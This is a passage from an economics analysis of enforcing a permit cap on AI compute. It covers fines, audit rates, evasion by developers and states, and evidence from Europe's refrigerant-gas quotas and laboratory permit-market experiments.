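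A developer that leaves 100,000 units uncovered when permits cost $4,000 each saves $400 million a year. A $1 million fine is 0.25 percent of that, or $10 per uncovered unit. Even if detection were certain, the fine would deter only violations of 250 units or fewer. With a 25 percent chance of detection, that limit falls to 62 units.

These results assume that the whole year's shortage counts as one violation, but how the law defines a violation can matter more than the size of the fine. The American sulphur dioxide law makes every excess ton a separate violation. If a compute law used the same wording and set a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, a developer short by 100,000 units would face a theoretical maximum of $100 billion.

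The European formula gives much larger fines but bases them on turnover, which is the wrong quantity. Deterring the same developer at 25 percent detection takes a fine of $1.6 billion, and 3 percent of turnover reaches that amount only if the company's revenue is above $53 billion. A start-up with $1 billion in revenue would face a maximum fine of about $30 million, even though it could buy just as many chips with investors' money.

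### Large fines and few audits

A regulator could try to avoid most detection work by setting a very large fine. The economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) makes the classic argument for this. Raising the probability of punishment takes more inspectors and courts, while raising a fine costs society almost nothing because the money only changes hands. In the invented example, a 1 percent chance of a $400,000 fine has the same expected cost as a 25 percent chance of a $16,000 fine, but requires 96 percent fewer audits.

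Stranlund and Chavez note that Becker's reasoning applies to permit markets. But they add that there are good theoretical and ethical objections to it, and that regulators don't follow it in practice.

The most important objection for AI is that a developer can't pay more than it has. At $400,000 a unit, the fine for 20,000 uncovered units would be $8 billion. If the regulator can collect only W from the developer, the threat of a larger fine adds nothing, and it needs a detection probability of at least

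π ≥ p·v/W

where v is the number of uncovered units. With $2 billion to collect, that is 4 percent for a violation of 20,000 units, but 20 percent for one of 100,000. Larger violations therefore need better detection, whatever fine the law names. The regulator can raise W by making parent companies liable or by requiring a deposit before a developer may run large data centres. A deposit also helps against a developer that expects to be bankrupt or out of reach before the case ends.

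Audits also make mistakes. If a covered unit has a chance ε of drawing a fine in error, buying a permit no longer removes the whole risk, and the condition becomes

(π − ε)·φ ≥ p

With ε at 5 percent, the smallest sufficient fine in the example rises from $16,000 to $20,000. Very large fines make an auditor's mistakes far more damaging. If an auditor wrongly found 6,000 uncovered units, an honest developer would owe $96 million at $16,000 a unit, but $2.4 billion at $400,000. Honest developers would protect themselves by holding spare permits, which would tighten the cap and raise the permit price.

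Courts may refuse to impose such large fines. The US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and the Supreme Court has struck down a forfeiture that was grossly disproportionate to the offence. Suppose a violator has a one-in-four chance of being fined, and judges uphold every $16,000 fine but only one in five at $64,000. Quadrupling the fine then lowers its expected cost from $4,000 to $3,200. A penalty set as a clear sum per unit seems more likely to be upheld. In 2013, the EU's Court of Justice upheld automatic carbon penalties against two Swedish paper companies that owned enough permits but hadn't surrendered them in time, and it left national judges no power to reduce the amount.

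Together these objections favour a fine several times the permit price, with enough margin to cover a price rise and an overestimate of π, the probability of detection. If the regulator's plausible range for π is 15 to 25 percent and the permit price could reach $6,000, a fixed fine has to be $40,000, and a fine set as a multiple of the permit price has to be about seven times that price. Both are well above the central estimates of $16,000 and four times, but a large developer could still pay them and a court could see the reason for the amount.

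### Penalties other than fines

If a developer can't pay a fine, the regulator can confiscate its chips. This amounts to fining the developer each chip's resale value, so with a 25 percent chance of detection and a $4,000 permit price, it deters only if the chip is worth at least $16,000. A new H100, at about $30,000, is worth enough, but a five-year-old chip probably isn't. If the developer rents its chips, the loss falls on the cloud company, which may be useful because it gives that company a reason to check its customers' permits.

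The regulator can also withhold permits. If the hypothetical developer loses its 80,000 free permits for one year, it loses $320 million. With a 25 percent chance of detection, the expected loss is $80 million, which equals what the developer saves by leaving 20,000 units uncovered. Under China's 2024 rules, a company that falsifies its data and refuses to correct them can lose between half and all of its next allocation.

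A ban on holding any permits goes further, but it doesn't grow with the violation. At a permit price of $4,000, the developer's 100,000 chips earn it at least $450 million a year more than their permits cost, so a one-year ban has an expected cost of at least $112 million. That outweighs the $80 million it saves on 20,000 uncovered units, but perhaps not the $400 million it would save by buying no permits at all. A banned developer, like one under a fixed quota, also gains everything a chip earns if it evades the limit, so the regulator has to watch it more closely during the ban than before. Governments may also hesitate to shut down a company whose models run in hospitals and banks.

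Shareholders bear the cost of a corporate fine, but executives can be punished personally for false reports. Since 2002, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act has required chief executives of American public companies to certify their financial reports, and knowingly certifying a false one can bring up to ten years in prison. Applying the same rule to compute reports might deter even a developer that expects to win a race and be little affected by the fine. But prosecutors have to prove what the executive knew, which gives executives a reason to know as little as possible. Requiring them to check the figures before signing would partly solve this problem.

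### When a government breaks the cap

All of these penalties need a court or regulator with power over the violator. Under an international cap, the violator may be a government, or a company its government protects. If a government fines a developer it owns, it only moves money between public accounts.

Fines on states work when another party already holds their money. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for ignoring an order about its disciplinary system for judges. Poland didn't pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds it owed Poland. Parties to a compute treaty could leave deposits with a third party, which could deduct fines in a similar way.

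Without such a deposit, a state can leave to avoid the penalty. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country that exceeded its emissions target for 2008 to 2012 owed 1.3 tonnes in the next period for each excess tonne and lost its right to sell permits. By the formula for permit multiples, 1.3 is enough when the chance of detection is above 77 percent, which seems attainable for national emissions. But Canada, which was far above its target, announced its withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later, before any penalty applied. World Trade Organization rules are milder. A country that wins a case may retaliate only up to the level of the continuing harm, a multiple of one, and gets no compensation for past harm.

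The remaining penalty is the loss of what the agreement provides. Suppose a deal is worth C a year to a government, and a single breach would bring it G. If the others end the deal when they discover the breach, the government complies when

G ≤ π·δ·C/(1 − δ)

where δ is how much it values a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. With an invented C of $20 billion, δ of 0.9 and 25 percent detection, the deal deters any breach worth less than $45 billion. If the government doubts that the deal will last, or expects a breach to give it a decisive lead, future benefits count for less. With δ at 0.5, the limit falls to $5 billion.

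Access to chips is the most obvious benefit to withhold, since so few companies can make the advanced ones. The Montreal Protocol similarly banned trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty. But a chip embargo works slowly. If chips last five years and a country replaces a fifth of them each year, it still has three-fifths of its capacity two years after deliveries stop. A government that needs only two years to reach its goal could accept an embargo.

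Destroying data centres, the last resort in Plan A, would take effect at once. But a threat to end the whole deal over 20,000 uncovered units is hard to believe, because the side that carried it out would lose the deal too. A treaty therefore needs smaller penalties for smaller violations, such as a lower compute allowance the following year, which the other governments would be willing to impose.

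## Predicting actual compute when some developers evade

When the penalty is too small relative to the permit price, some developers evade the cap and buy fewer permits. This leaves more permits for others and lowers their price, so honest developers run more compute too. To predict how much compute the country will actually run, a regulator therefore has to work out the permit price and the amount of evasion together.

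### How a flat fine holds down the permit price

In the larger invented market, a permit costs p = 10,000 − 1,000·E when developers run E million units in total. Suppose the fine is a flat $12,000 a unit and the regulator finds a quarter of uncovered compute, so that an uncovered unit costs $3,000 in fines on average. Under a cap of 6 million units, full compliance would bring the permit price to $4,000. But at that price developers would save an average of $1,000 on each unit they left uncovered, so they would all want to sell their permits. The price therefore falls to $3,000, where a permit costs the same as the average fine and developers are willing to hold all 6 million permits.

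At $3,000, developers want to run 7 million units. They have permits for 6 million of them, and the other million are uncovered.

Now suppose the regulator cuts the cap to 4 million. Full compliance would need a price of $6,000, but nobody will pay more than $3,000 for a permit. Developers still want 7 million units at that price, so they still run 7 million, and 3 million are now uncovered. The regulator has withdrawn 2 million permits, and developers haven't switched off a single chip. With any flat fine φ and detection probability π,

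actual compute = the cap, or demand at a price of π·φ, whichever is larger

The regulator's records could show full compliance even when some developers evade the cap. If evaders report only the compute their permits cover, developers surrender all 4 million permits and reported compute falls by a third. An unchanged permit price would be one sign of evasion.

If the regulator auctions the permits, developers even pay the same total under both caps. With 6 million permits, they pay $18 billion at auction and expect to pay $3 billion in fines. With 4 million, they pay $12 billion and expect to pay $9 billion. The system works like a tax of $3,000 on every unit, and the cap only determines how much of it developers pay at auction. To reduce actual compute, the regulator has to raise the fine or strengthen the audits. Each $1,000 added to the fine raises the expected penalty by $250 and removes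 250,000 units, until the fine reaches $16,000 under the cap of 6 million or $24,000 under the cap of 4 million. From that point on, developers comply and the cap determines total compute.

When some developers evade, compute still goes to whoever can earn the most from it, because evaders choose their number of chips by the same rule as honest developers. Malik proved this for pollution permits when audits are random or depend only on the size of the violation. Stranlund concludes that the main effect of weak enforcement is that total emissions exceed the number of permits. He also reports Juan-Pablo Montero's finding that weak enforcement can favour permit trading over a tax when the cost of the cap is uncertain, because the expected fine limits that cost.

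### When the fine rises with the violation

A tighter cap does reduce actual compute if evasion gets more expensive as developers do more of it. Take the rising fine from the earlier examples, which starts at $12,000 and goes up by 40 cents with each unit a developer leaves uncovered. At 25 percent detection, the expected fine for a developer's next unit starts at $3,000 and rises by 10 cents a unit. If the market has 100 similar developers, a million uncovered units means 10,000 for each of them, which adds $1,000. With the cap L also in millions, the expected fine for one more uncovered unit is

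3,000 + 1,000·(E − L)

Developers leave units uncovered until this equals the permit price:

10,000 − 1,000·E = 3,000 + 1,000·(E − L)

E = 3.5 + 0.5·L

The formula holds for caps below 7 million. Above that, the permit price is under $3,000 and everyone complies.

| Fine and cap | Permit price | Legal holdings | Actual compute | Uncovered compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fine, cap of 6 million | $3,000 | 6 million | 7 million | 1 million |
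| Flat fine, cap of 4 million | $3,000 | 4 million | 7 million | 3 million |
| Rising fine, cap of 6 million | $3,500 | 6 million | 6.5 million | 0.5 million |
| Rising fine, cap of 4 million | $4,500 | 4 million | 5.5 million | 1.5 million |

Under the rising fine, a cut of 2 million permits removes 1 million units of actual compute and turns another million from legal into uncovered. To get the general rule, let the permit price rise by b dollars for every million units developers stop running, and let the expected fine rise by s dollars for every million they leave uncovered. Suppose the regulator cuts the cap by ΔL and actual compute falls by ΔE. The permit price goes up by b·ΔE. Uncovered compute grows by ΔL − ΔE, so the expected fine goes up by s·(ΔL − ΔE). The two must stay equal, which gives

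ΔE / ΔL = s / (b + s) = k / (1 + k), where k = s/b

Actual compute doesn't fall at all if k is 0, as with a flat fine, and falls by half the cut if k is 1. If developers have no good substitute for compute, b is large and k is small. If the permit price in the example rose by $2,000 instead of $1,000 with every million units removed, actual compute would fall by only a third of any cut.

On the penalty side, s depends on the detection probability, how steeply the fine rises, and how many developers share the evasion. With 10 developers instead of 100, a million uncovered units would be 100,000 per developer, k would be 10, and actual compute would fall by 91 percent of any cut in the cap. A cap of 4 million would then hold actual compute to about 4.3 million. But a developer can avoid the higher fines by splitting itself into ten companies, each of which starts at the bottom of the fine schedule.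 A law with a rising fine therefore has to add up violations across all the companies under one parent.

Raising the penalty reduces violations by less than a regulator would expect from the current permit price, because former evaders buy permits and push the price up. Suppose the cap is 6 million units, permits sell for $3,500, and the regulator raises the whole fine schedule by $2,000, so that the expected fine starts at $3,500. Evasion would stop if permits stayed at $3,500, but the added demand raises their price to $3,750, and 250,000 units stay uncovered. Stranlund notes that in theory the higher penalty always outweighs the price increase, so stricter enforcement still reduces violations.

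The number s can also be negative, because a regulator with a fixed number of inspectors may catch a smaller share of uncovered compute as the amount grows. Suppose the fine is flat at $12,000 and the expected fine drops by $500 with each million uncovered units. A cap of 6 million then leads to 8 million units of actual compute, and a cap of 5 million leads to 9 million. Each million permits the regulator withdraws adds a million units of actual compute, because the additional evasion reduces the share that inspectors catch and so lowers the expected fine for everyone. Before tightening a cap, a regulator should make sure that its audit capacity can grow with the number of violations.

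### When the fine falls with the permit price

A price-linked penalty, set at m times the permit price, doesn't require guessing future permit prices, but it can fail completely. If m is below 1/π, evading is cheaper than buying a permit at every positive price.

Suppose the fine is four times the permit price and the regulator catches only 20 percent of uncovered compute, not the 25 percent it planned for. When a permit costs $4,000, the average fine per uncovered unit is $3,200, so developers sell their permits. A flat fine would eventually stop the permit price from falling, but this fine falls with the price. At $400 a permit, the average fine is $320. Because it is always 80 percent of the permit price, developers have no reason to hold permits at any price above zero. When the price reaches zero, so does the fine, and developers run all 10 million units they would have run without a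 cap.

Actual compute is much less sensitive to the same mistake under a flat fine of $16,000. At 20 percent detection, the expected fine is $3,200, so actual compute under a cap of 6 million rises to 6.8 million instead of 10 million.

In practice the collapse would take longer or stop early. If the law bases the penalty on last year's average permit price, each year's price is 80 percent of the one before, falling to $3,200, then $2,560, then $2,048. Actual compute reaches 8 million in the third year, which gives the regulator time to notice. Evasion may also have other costs. If running a unit without a permit costs an extra c, developers comply when p ≤ π·m·p + c, so the price can't stay above c/(1 − π·m). With c at $500, the price in the example stops falling at $2,500 and actual compute stops rising at 7.5 million.

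The simplest protection is to charge a fixed sum or a multiple of the permit price, whichever is larger. With a minimum of $16,000 and a multiple of four, the fine rises when permits get more expensive, and overestimating π does no more harm than under the flat fine.

### When one developer can move the market

The analysis so far has assumed that no single developer is large enough to affect the permit price. Malik warned in 1990 that in a market with few companies, even one evader can change what all the others do. Suppose everyone complies with the cap of 6 million units except one developer, which accounts for a fifth of the demand for compute and leaves 500,000 units uncovered. The permit price falls from $4,000 to $3,500, and total compute rises by 500,000 units. The evader runs only 100,000 of those extra units. Honest developers run the other 400,000 legally, with permits the evader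 would have bought. If inspectors catch the evader and it buys permits for all its compute the next year, the price returns to $4,000 and the honest developers have to cut back.

Malik thought evasion was more likely to lower the permit price, but he couldn't rule out that it sometimes raises it. If auditors are less suspicious of companies that hold many permits, an evader has a reason to buy more.

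A developer that knows it can move the price will take advantage of it. Malik's *Further Results on Permit Markets with Market Power and Cheating* (2002) studies a market in which one dominant company sets its sales or purchases with the price in mind, while many smaller ones take the price as given and may cheat. His analysis is algebraic, but the invented market can show the main results. Suppose one developer accounts for half of the demand for compute and receives all 6 million permits free. (This is extreme, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.)

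If nobody cheats, the large developer sells 2 million permits at $6,000 and uses 4 million. It could sell 3 million, but the price would drop to $4,000, so it would earn the same $12 billion and lose the use of a million chips. Its market power raises the price by half, and the fine needed to deter the smaller developers rises from $16,000 to $24,000.

Suppose the smaller developers face a flat expected fine of $3,000, while the large one complies. The smaller developers won't pay more than $3,000 for a permit, so the large developer can't gain by withholding permits to push the price higher.

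| Case, with a cap of 6 million | Permit price | Large developer runs | Smaller developers run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive market, everyone complies | $4,000 | 3 million | 3 million | 6 million |
| Dominant seller, everyone complies | $6,000 | 4 million | 2 million | 6 million |
| Dominant seller, smaller developers can evade | $3,000 | 3.5 million | 3.5 million | 7 million |

Malik's central point is that a small company can leave a unit uncovered instead of buying a permit, so the chance to cheat makes it more sensitive to the permit price and weakens the seller's power over it. He concludes that some cheating by small companies can be good for society, because it moves them closer to the share they would have had in a competitive market. If cheating is severe, however, the harm from extra pollution outweighs this benefit. A regulator mainly worried about a few companies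 controlling AI might therefore accept some evasion, but one worried about total compute would do better to both stop the seller from dominating the market and punish evasion.

The dominant developer may also leave permits unused. If the cap rises to 8 million, with all permits again going to that developer and everyone complying, it earns the most by selling 2.5 million permits at $5,000. It has profitable work for only 5 million chips, so it leaves half a million permits unused. In a competitive market, permits would cost $2,000. A high permit price is therefore not proof that a cap is tight. Malik shows that such a developer needs no enforcement, since it holds more permits than it can use. If the smaller developers could evade at an expected cost of $3,000, the dominant one would sell them 3.5 million permits at that price and use the rest itself, and nobody would cheat.

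Malik finds that a company wastes permits only if it received more than it can use, for example because it switched to a cleaner technology after the regulator had worked out its allocation. It never buys permits to waste them. This conclusion is less certain for AI, because the company in Malik's model cares about its own profits from polluting and trading. A developer in a race may also gain when its rivals have less compute, so it could buy permits to stop rivals from using them. A limit on how many permits one company may hold would address this directly.

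The regulator can influence how much each developer cheats through its allocation of free permits. Van Egteren and Weber (1996), in *Marketable Permits, Market Power, and Cheating*, found that a dominant company cheats less the more permits it receives. Malik also finds that when companies cheat, giving the dominant company exactly the permits it will use generally isn't best. But one step in his argument looks wrong. He says that a higher permit price reduces smaller companies' violations, but his own demand equation implies that it increases them. Giving the biggest developer generous free permits may well reduce its cheating but increase cheating by everyone else.

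Malik's results are for a permit market with one powerful company, but frontier AI has several large developers. He expects the results to hold with several, because an earlier study of such markets reached much the same conclusions as the work on markets with one.

### Europe's quotas on refrigerant gases

The European Union has a shrinking cap on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), and there is a large black market in them. HFCs are gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, and most of them warm the climate far more than carbon dioxide does. Since 2015, companies that produce HFCs in the EU or import them in bulk have needed quota, which the European Commission measures in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The Commission at first gave out quota for free, but since the 2025 allocation it has charged €3 a tonne. Companies trade some of the quota, and the average market price in mid-2025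 was about €16 a tonne.

The EU's HFC quota fell from roughly 170 million tonnes in 2017 to about 101 million in 2018, and in 2021 it dropped to 45 percent of the 2015 baseline. It will fall from about 43 million tonnes to 22 million in 2027. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) found that prices of the HFCs with the strongest warming effect peaked in early 2018 at 6 to 13 times their original level, and that reported supply fell by 47 percent between 2015 and 2019.

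Legal supply therefore met the law's requirements. Nobody knows how much gas was imported without quota, and most estimates come from groups with a stake in the answer.

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a British campaign group, compared customs data with companies' reports and found an extra 14.8 million tonnes in 2017, or 8.7 percent of the quota. For 2018 it estimated 16.3 million tonnes, or 16 percent. The trade group for refrigerant producers, who lose sales to smugglers, put illegal imports in 2018 at up to 34 million tonnes, a third of the quota, according to Cooling Post's *Commission questions illegal F-gas figures*. EFCTC's *The Biggest Black Market You've Never Heard Of* (2020), from the same trade group, pointed to a surge in Chinese exports to the EU's neighbours and calculated that 15 million tonnes of this gas were most likely headed for the EU. In 2021 the EIA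 raised its estimate to between 20 and 30 percent of legal trade. Its next study gave no new figure, but the agency thought little had changed, according to TRT World.

The European Commission's *Indications of illegal HFC trade based on an analysis of data* (2019) raises serious objections to the early estimates. The EIA made its 2018 estimate before companies had filed their reports and assumed that European factories produced 49.6 million tonnes, but the factories reported 35.3 million. With the reported data, sales that needed quota came to 100.2 million tonnes instead of 117.4 million, so the apparent excess over the quota disappeared.

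The Commission also doubted the Chinese export figures. They exceeded European import records in 2016 and 2018 but not in 2017, and in 2016 prices had barely risen, so smuggling paid little. Exporters may not know where a shipment will end up, and landlocked countries such as Austria hardly appear in the data.

Smuggling may still have been large, because gas that never passes through customs appears in neither importers' reports nor customs records. The two matched closely in 2018, at 111 million tonnes and 109 million tonnes respectively. The Commission concluded that most illegal trade bypasses customs and that it couldn't estimate the amount, and it kept this position in its 2022 assessment. Local evidence suggests that the illegal share varies a lot. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026) describes a 2019 survey of car repair shops in the German state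 of Hesse, which found that about a quarter of one common refrigerant was illegal.

Even the highest estimate of smuggling is consistent with a real fall in supply. If the producers were right about 2018, there was no smuggling in 2017, and importers used all their quota in both years, actual supply fell from 170 million tonnes to 135 million, a drop half as large as the cut in quota. If illegal supply was already 14.8 million tonnes in 2017, the drop was about 70 percent as large as the cut. Changes in stocks could raise or lower these figures.

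The first case fits a k of about 1, but a flat expected penalty could produce the same result, so we can't infer k from this. In the invented market with the flat $12,000 fine, cutting permits from 8 million to 6 million lowers actual compute from 8 million to 7 million, which is also half of the cut. The next cut doesn't lower actual compute at all. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require estimates of illegal supply made in the same way before and after the 2021 cut, and the published estimates don't allow that comparison.

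Prices don't show how much illegal gas was sold either. By late 2021 they had fallen to between two and seven times their 2014 level, despite the smaller quota. The Commission accepted that illegal gas may have contributed to an earlier part of that fall. But supermarkets were also replacing their equipment, and by 2019 Europe had over 40,000 refrigeration systems that ran on carbon dioxide. Both would lower the price of quota, though only illegal gas breaks the cap. Prices have since risen to about ten times their starting level.

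The difference between legal and illegal prices is easier to interpret. At €16 per tonne of CO2 equivalent, quota adds about €62 to the cost of a kilogram of R-404A, a refrigerant common in supermarkets. Service companies paid around €80 a kilogram for it, while Italian traders approached by the EIA, a campaign group, in 2025 offered it at an average of €38. At that price they can't have been paying the market rate for quota. The EIA chose to investigate only a few sellers, so their prices are weak evidence of the size of the illegal market.

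### How Europe changed its penalties

Under the 2014 rules, a company that exceeded its quota lost twice the excess from its later allocations. By the formula for permit multiples, this penalty deters a hidden violation only if the chance of detection is at least 50 percent, and it doesn't affect a smuggler who has no quota to lose. National governments set the other penalties. The Commission found that these varied widely, which lets smugglers enter through the most lenient country, and thought some might be too low to deter anyone.

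Some owners also registered several companies, including some with little more than a mailing address, to collect more shares of the quota reserved for newcomers. By 2019 there were more than 20 times as many bulk importers as in 2012. The shares became so small that in 2021, 78 percent of quota holders fell below the size at which an independent auditor had to verify their reports, though they accounted for only 12.6 percent of the reported gas. Compute regulators who exempt small developers from audits should expect the number of small developers to grow.

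A 2024 law closed some of these gaps. Newcomers need three years of experience in the trade, and only one company may register at each address. Each country's maximum fine must be at least five times the market value of the gas, or eight times for a repeat offence within five years. A company that exceeds its quota still loses quota equal to twice the excess.

One Italian importer told EIA investigators that €200,000 invested in gas would return about €500,000. If a smuggler on those terms loses the gas when caught and also pays a fine of five times its sale value, smuggling stops being profitable on average when the chance of getting caught reaches 10 percent. That threshold falls to 6.7 percent if the fine is eight times the sale value, and rises to 30 percent if judges impose a fine equal to only the sale value.

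Seizures suggest that the real chance may be lower than any of these. The gas in the European estimate of illegal trade, 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, would weigh between about 7,600 and 21,000 tonnes, depending on its type. In 2024, a record year, a worldwide customs operation seized about 345 tonnes of HFCs and ozone-depleting chemicals. That is between 2 and 5 percent of the European estimate, although other seizures would raise the share and the estimate is doubtful. According to the EIA, illegal trade remains high under the new law. It blames a rule that requires traders to show quota when gas enters the EU but not when they resell it. Germany has required proof at every sale since 2021.

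The new fine has a feature worth copying. It depends on the value of the gas, which would be worth something even if quota cost nothing, so the fine can't fall to zero as a multiple of the permit price can. In the invented market, a unit of compute costs $20,000 a year to supply. If the law fined evaders one year's full value of the compute, 20,000 + p, developers who face 25 percent detection would comply as long as

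p ≤ 0.25·(20,000 + p), or p ≤ $6,667

That is enough for a cap of 4 million. If the regulator caught only 20 percent, the limit would be $5,000, and actual compute would settle at 5 million instead of returning to 10 million.

### How chips differ from gases

Illegal refrigerant is chemically the same as legal refrigerant, and a chip computes just as well without a permit as with one. In both cases the cap creates a right that is separate from the product, so somebody has to check after the sale that the two still match. The HFC market shows the effects of a cap without these checks.

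Compute should be easier to check than HFCs. Europe's HFCs go into roughly 10 million small commercial refrigerators, 100 million air-conditioning systems in buildings and 200 million older vehicles, while most AI compute is in data centres owned by a limited number of companies. A rising fine is also more effective when there are a few large users, because each one's violation grows quickly. But many HFC users could switch to an alternative, such as carbon dioxide, ammonia or propane. AI developers have no comparable replacement for chips, so demand for compute is probably steeper, and a smaller share of any cut in the cap would become a cut in actual compute.

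The most important difference between refrigerant and chips is how long they last. Refrigerant leaks out, so owners have to buy more and a cut in quota soon affects them, whereas a chip keeps working for years. The formula E = 3.5 + 0.5·L assumes that developers save the full $20,000 cost of a unit by not running it, which is true only before they buy the chip.

Suppose developers own 6.5 million chips when the regulator cuts the cap from 6 million to 4 million under the rising fine, and that, as before, switching a chip off saves only $2,000 a year. Even the least valuable chip earns $23,500, so its owner would lose $21,500 by idling it. If all 6.5 million chips keep running, the expected fine for the last uncovered unit is $5,500, which is less than that loss. No developer would switch anything off, and uncovered compute would jump from 0.5 million units to 2.5 million. Actual compute would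 fall to the predicted 5.5 million only as the old chips wore out and their owners did not replace them.

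## Checking the theory against laboratory permit markets

Nobody knows how much illegal refrigerant entered Europe, so we can't tell from that market what share of a cut in permits becomes a cut in actual use. In a laboratory market, the experimenter can count every unit people produce, with or without a permit. Since the early 2000s, economists have used such markets to test whether people comply once the expected fine reaches the permit price, and how much they evade when it doesn't.

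### How a laboratory permit market works

Murphy and Stranlund (2006) recruited 138 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and had them trade in groups of eight. Participants clicked a button to produce units of an imaginary good. Half of them earned $17 in laboratory money for the first unit, $16 for the second and so on, while the other half earned $16, then $14, then $12. The rules required a permit for every unit, but the software let people produce without one. The instructions didn't mention pollution, so that participants' views on the environment wouldn't affect their choices.

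Each round lasted five minutes. Participants could trade permits throughout but had to finish producing after four minutes, which left them a minute to cover any shortage of permits. The computer then audited each person with a probability they knew in advance, and fined anyone who had produced more units than they had permits. Each additional uncovered unit raised the fine by more than the one before. After 12 rounds, participants exchanged their laboratory money for about $14 in cash on average, and they also received $7 for turning up.

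Murphy and Stranlund compared three levels of enforcement. In the first, the computer audited people 70 percent of the time and the fine for the first uncovered unit was about $7, for an expected fine of about $5. In the second, it audited them 35 percent of the time, but the fine was about $15, so the expected fine was again about $5. The third combined the lower audit rate with a fine of about $5, for an expected fine of less than $2. Each market had either 56 permits or 28. In every case the expected fine for the first uncovered unit was below the predicted permit price, so in theory everyone should have violated.

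### What happened when permits were scarce

*Imperfect Enforcement of Emissions Trading and Industry Welfare* (Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon, 2008) totals the violations in what appear to be the same markets. The table gives average permit prices in laboratory dollars and the average number of uncovered units per round for a whole group of eight.

| Permits | Audit rate and first fine | Price predicted | Price observed | Uncovered units predicted | Uncovered units observed |
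|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 70%, about $7 | $6.00–6.20 | $7.09 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 56 | 35%, about $15 | $6.00–6.20 | $6.74 | 8 | 8.9 |
| 56 | 35%, about $5 | $4.00 | $3.97 | 20 | 20.3 |
| 28 | 70%, about $7 | $8.00–8.20 | $9.61 | 24 | 20.4 |
| 28 | 35%, about $15 | $8.00–8.20 | $13.26 | 24 | 12.4 |
| 28 | 35%, about $5 | $6.00 | $8.11 | 36 | 27.7 |

With 56 permits, the theory predicted violations almost exactly. With 28, participants violated much less than predicted.

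These numbers also provide a check on the formula k/(1 + k), which predicts what share of a cut in permits becomes a cut in actual use. In this market, the permit price rises by $1 for every six units that participants stop producing. The expected fine for the next uncovered unit rises by $1 when each of the eight participants leaves one more unit uncovered, or eight units in total. That makes k equal to (1/8)/(1/6), or 0.75, so production should fall by 43 percent of any cut in permits. When the number of permits fell by 28, production fell by more than the formula predicts in all three cases: by 54 percent of the cut with frequent audits, 89 percent with rare audits and large fines, and 74 percent with weak enforcement.

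The oddest result came from the market with 28 permits, rare audits and large fines, where participants paid $13.26 on average for a permit, although leaving one more unit uncovered would have cost most of them $6 or $7 in expected fines. They may have paid more attention to the size of the fine than to the odds of paying it. If developers did the same, a regulator could rely more on large fines and less on audits. But this result comes from only three groups of eight people, and nothing similar happened with 56 permits. Across all their markets, Murphy and Stranlund found no significant difference between frequent audits with small fines and rare audits with large ones.

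### The direct and market effects of enforcement

The direct effect of stronger enforcement is fewer violations. Its market effect, a higher permit price as evaders buy permits, brings some violations back.

Murphy and Stranlund measured both effects by comparing the weak level of enforcement with the two stronger ones. Stronger enforcement reduced violations by 1.66 units per person at an unchanged permit price. It also raised the price by $2.56, which increased violations by 0.31 units, so violations fell by 1.35 units per person overall.

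| Effect on each person's violations | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | −3.60 | −1.66 |
| Market effect | +2.10 | +0.31 |
| Total | −1.50 | −1.35 |

In theory, the market effect offsets a share 1/(1 + k) of the direct effect. When k is 0.75, that share is 57 percent. This is close to the 58 percent Murphy and Stranlund calculated for their market, but the observed share was only 18 percent.

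The theory predicted the total effect closely but greatly overestimated both of its parts. Participants reacted to enforcement less than half as strongly as predicted, and they hardly reacted to the permit price. Each extra dollar on the price added 0.12 units to each person's violation, compared with a prediction of about one unit. Developers with staff who watch the permit price every day would probably react to it more strongly than these students did, so a regulator should expect a larger market effect.

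The market effect was stronger on whether participants violated at all. Murphy and Stranlund (2004), in *Direct and Market Effects of Enforcing Emissions Trading Programs*, an earlier version of the paper, report that participants complied 27 percent of the time, although the theory predicted that everyone would violate in every round. For one group of participants, stronger enforcement would have cut the estimated chance of a violation from 99 percent to 48 percent if the permit price had stayed the same. Because the price rose, the chance fell only to 69 percent. Across six such comparisons, the market effect offset 30 to 54 percent of the direct effect.

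As the theory predicts, stronger enforcement reduced production only by raising the permit price. Because of this price effect, a regulator that concentrates enforcement on a few developers can increase violations by the rest. The targeted developers buy more permits, which raises the price and gives the others more reason to violate. This can't happen under fixed quotas, because no permit price connects one company's decision to another's.

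### Who violated, and who didn't

Murphy and Stranlund's 2005 study extended the experiment to 176 students and added a level of enforcement strict enough that everyone should have complied. The computer audited people 70 percent of the time and fined them about $19 for the first unit not covered by a permit, so the expected fine for that unit was about $13.25. This is the most direct test of the condition a regulator would rely on.

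With 28 permits, the average permit price was $12.57, just below the expected fine, and the average violation was about 0.3 uncovered units per participant. With 56 permits divided equally, the price was about $8 and the average violation fell to about 0.1 units. Keeping the expected fine above the permit price therefore kept violations low, and a wider margin between the two removed most of the violations that remained.

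They also tested the prediction that a company's own costs don't affect how far it exceeds its permits. Some groups had the same permits but couldn't trade them, so the permits acted as fixed limits. With tight limits and weak enforcement, participants who earned more from each unit exceeded their limits by 5.0 units on average, and the others by 2.1. When participants could trade, the averages were 3.7 and 3.3. Across all the trading markets, the difference due to earnings was too small to distinguish from zero.

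Whether someone had to buy permits did matter. To separate this effect from that of earnings, Murphy and Stranlund reversed the allocation in some markets, giving 13 permits to each high earner and one to everybody else. The high earners then had permits to sell, and they violated less than the others. Overall, predicted sellers left about 0.65 fewer units uncovered by permits than predicted buyers did.

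In theory, the way free permits are allocated shouldn't affect violations or the permit price. But sellers in the laboratory kept more permits than predicted, which raised the price. With 56 permits and weak enforcement, reversing the allocation raised the average price from $3.97 to $6.50. A compute regulator that based its fine on the lower price would set it almost 40 percent too low.

Sellers may have held on to their permits simply because they owned them, but Murphy and Stranlund are reluctant to accept this explanation because prices quickly reached the predicted level in markets where cheating was impossible. Given the difference between buyers and sellers, a regulator that wants to find the largest violations has some reason to audit buyers first. It has less reason to expect those audits to reduce violations more than audits of sellers would, since stronger enforcement reduced violations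 by statistically similar amounts in both groups.

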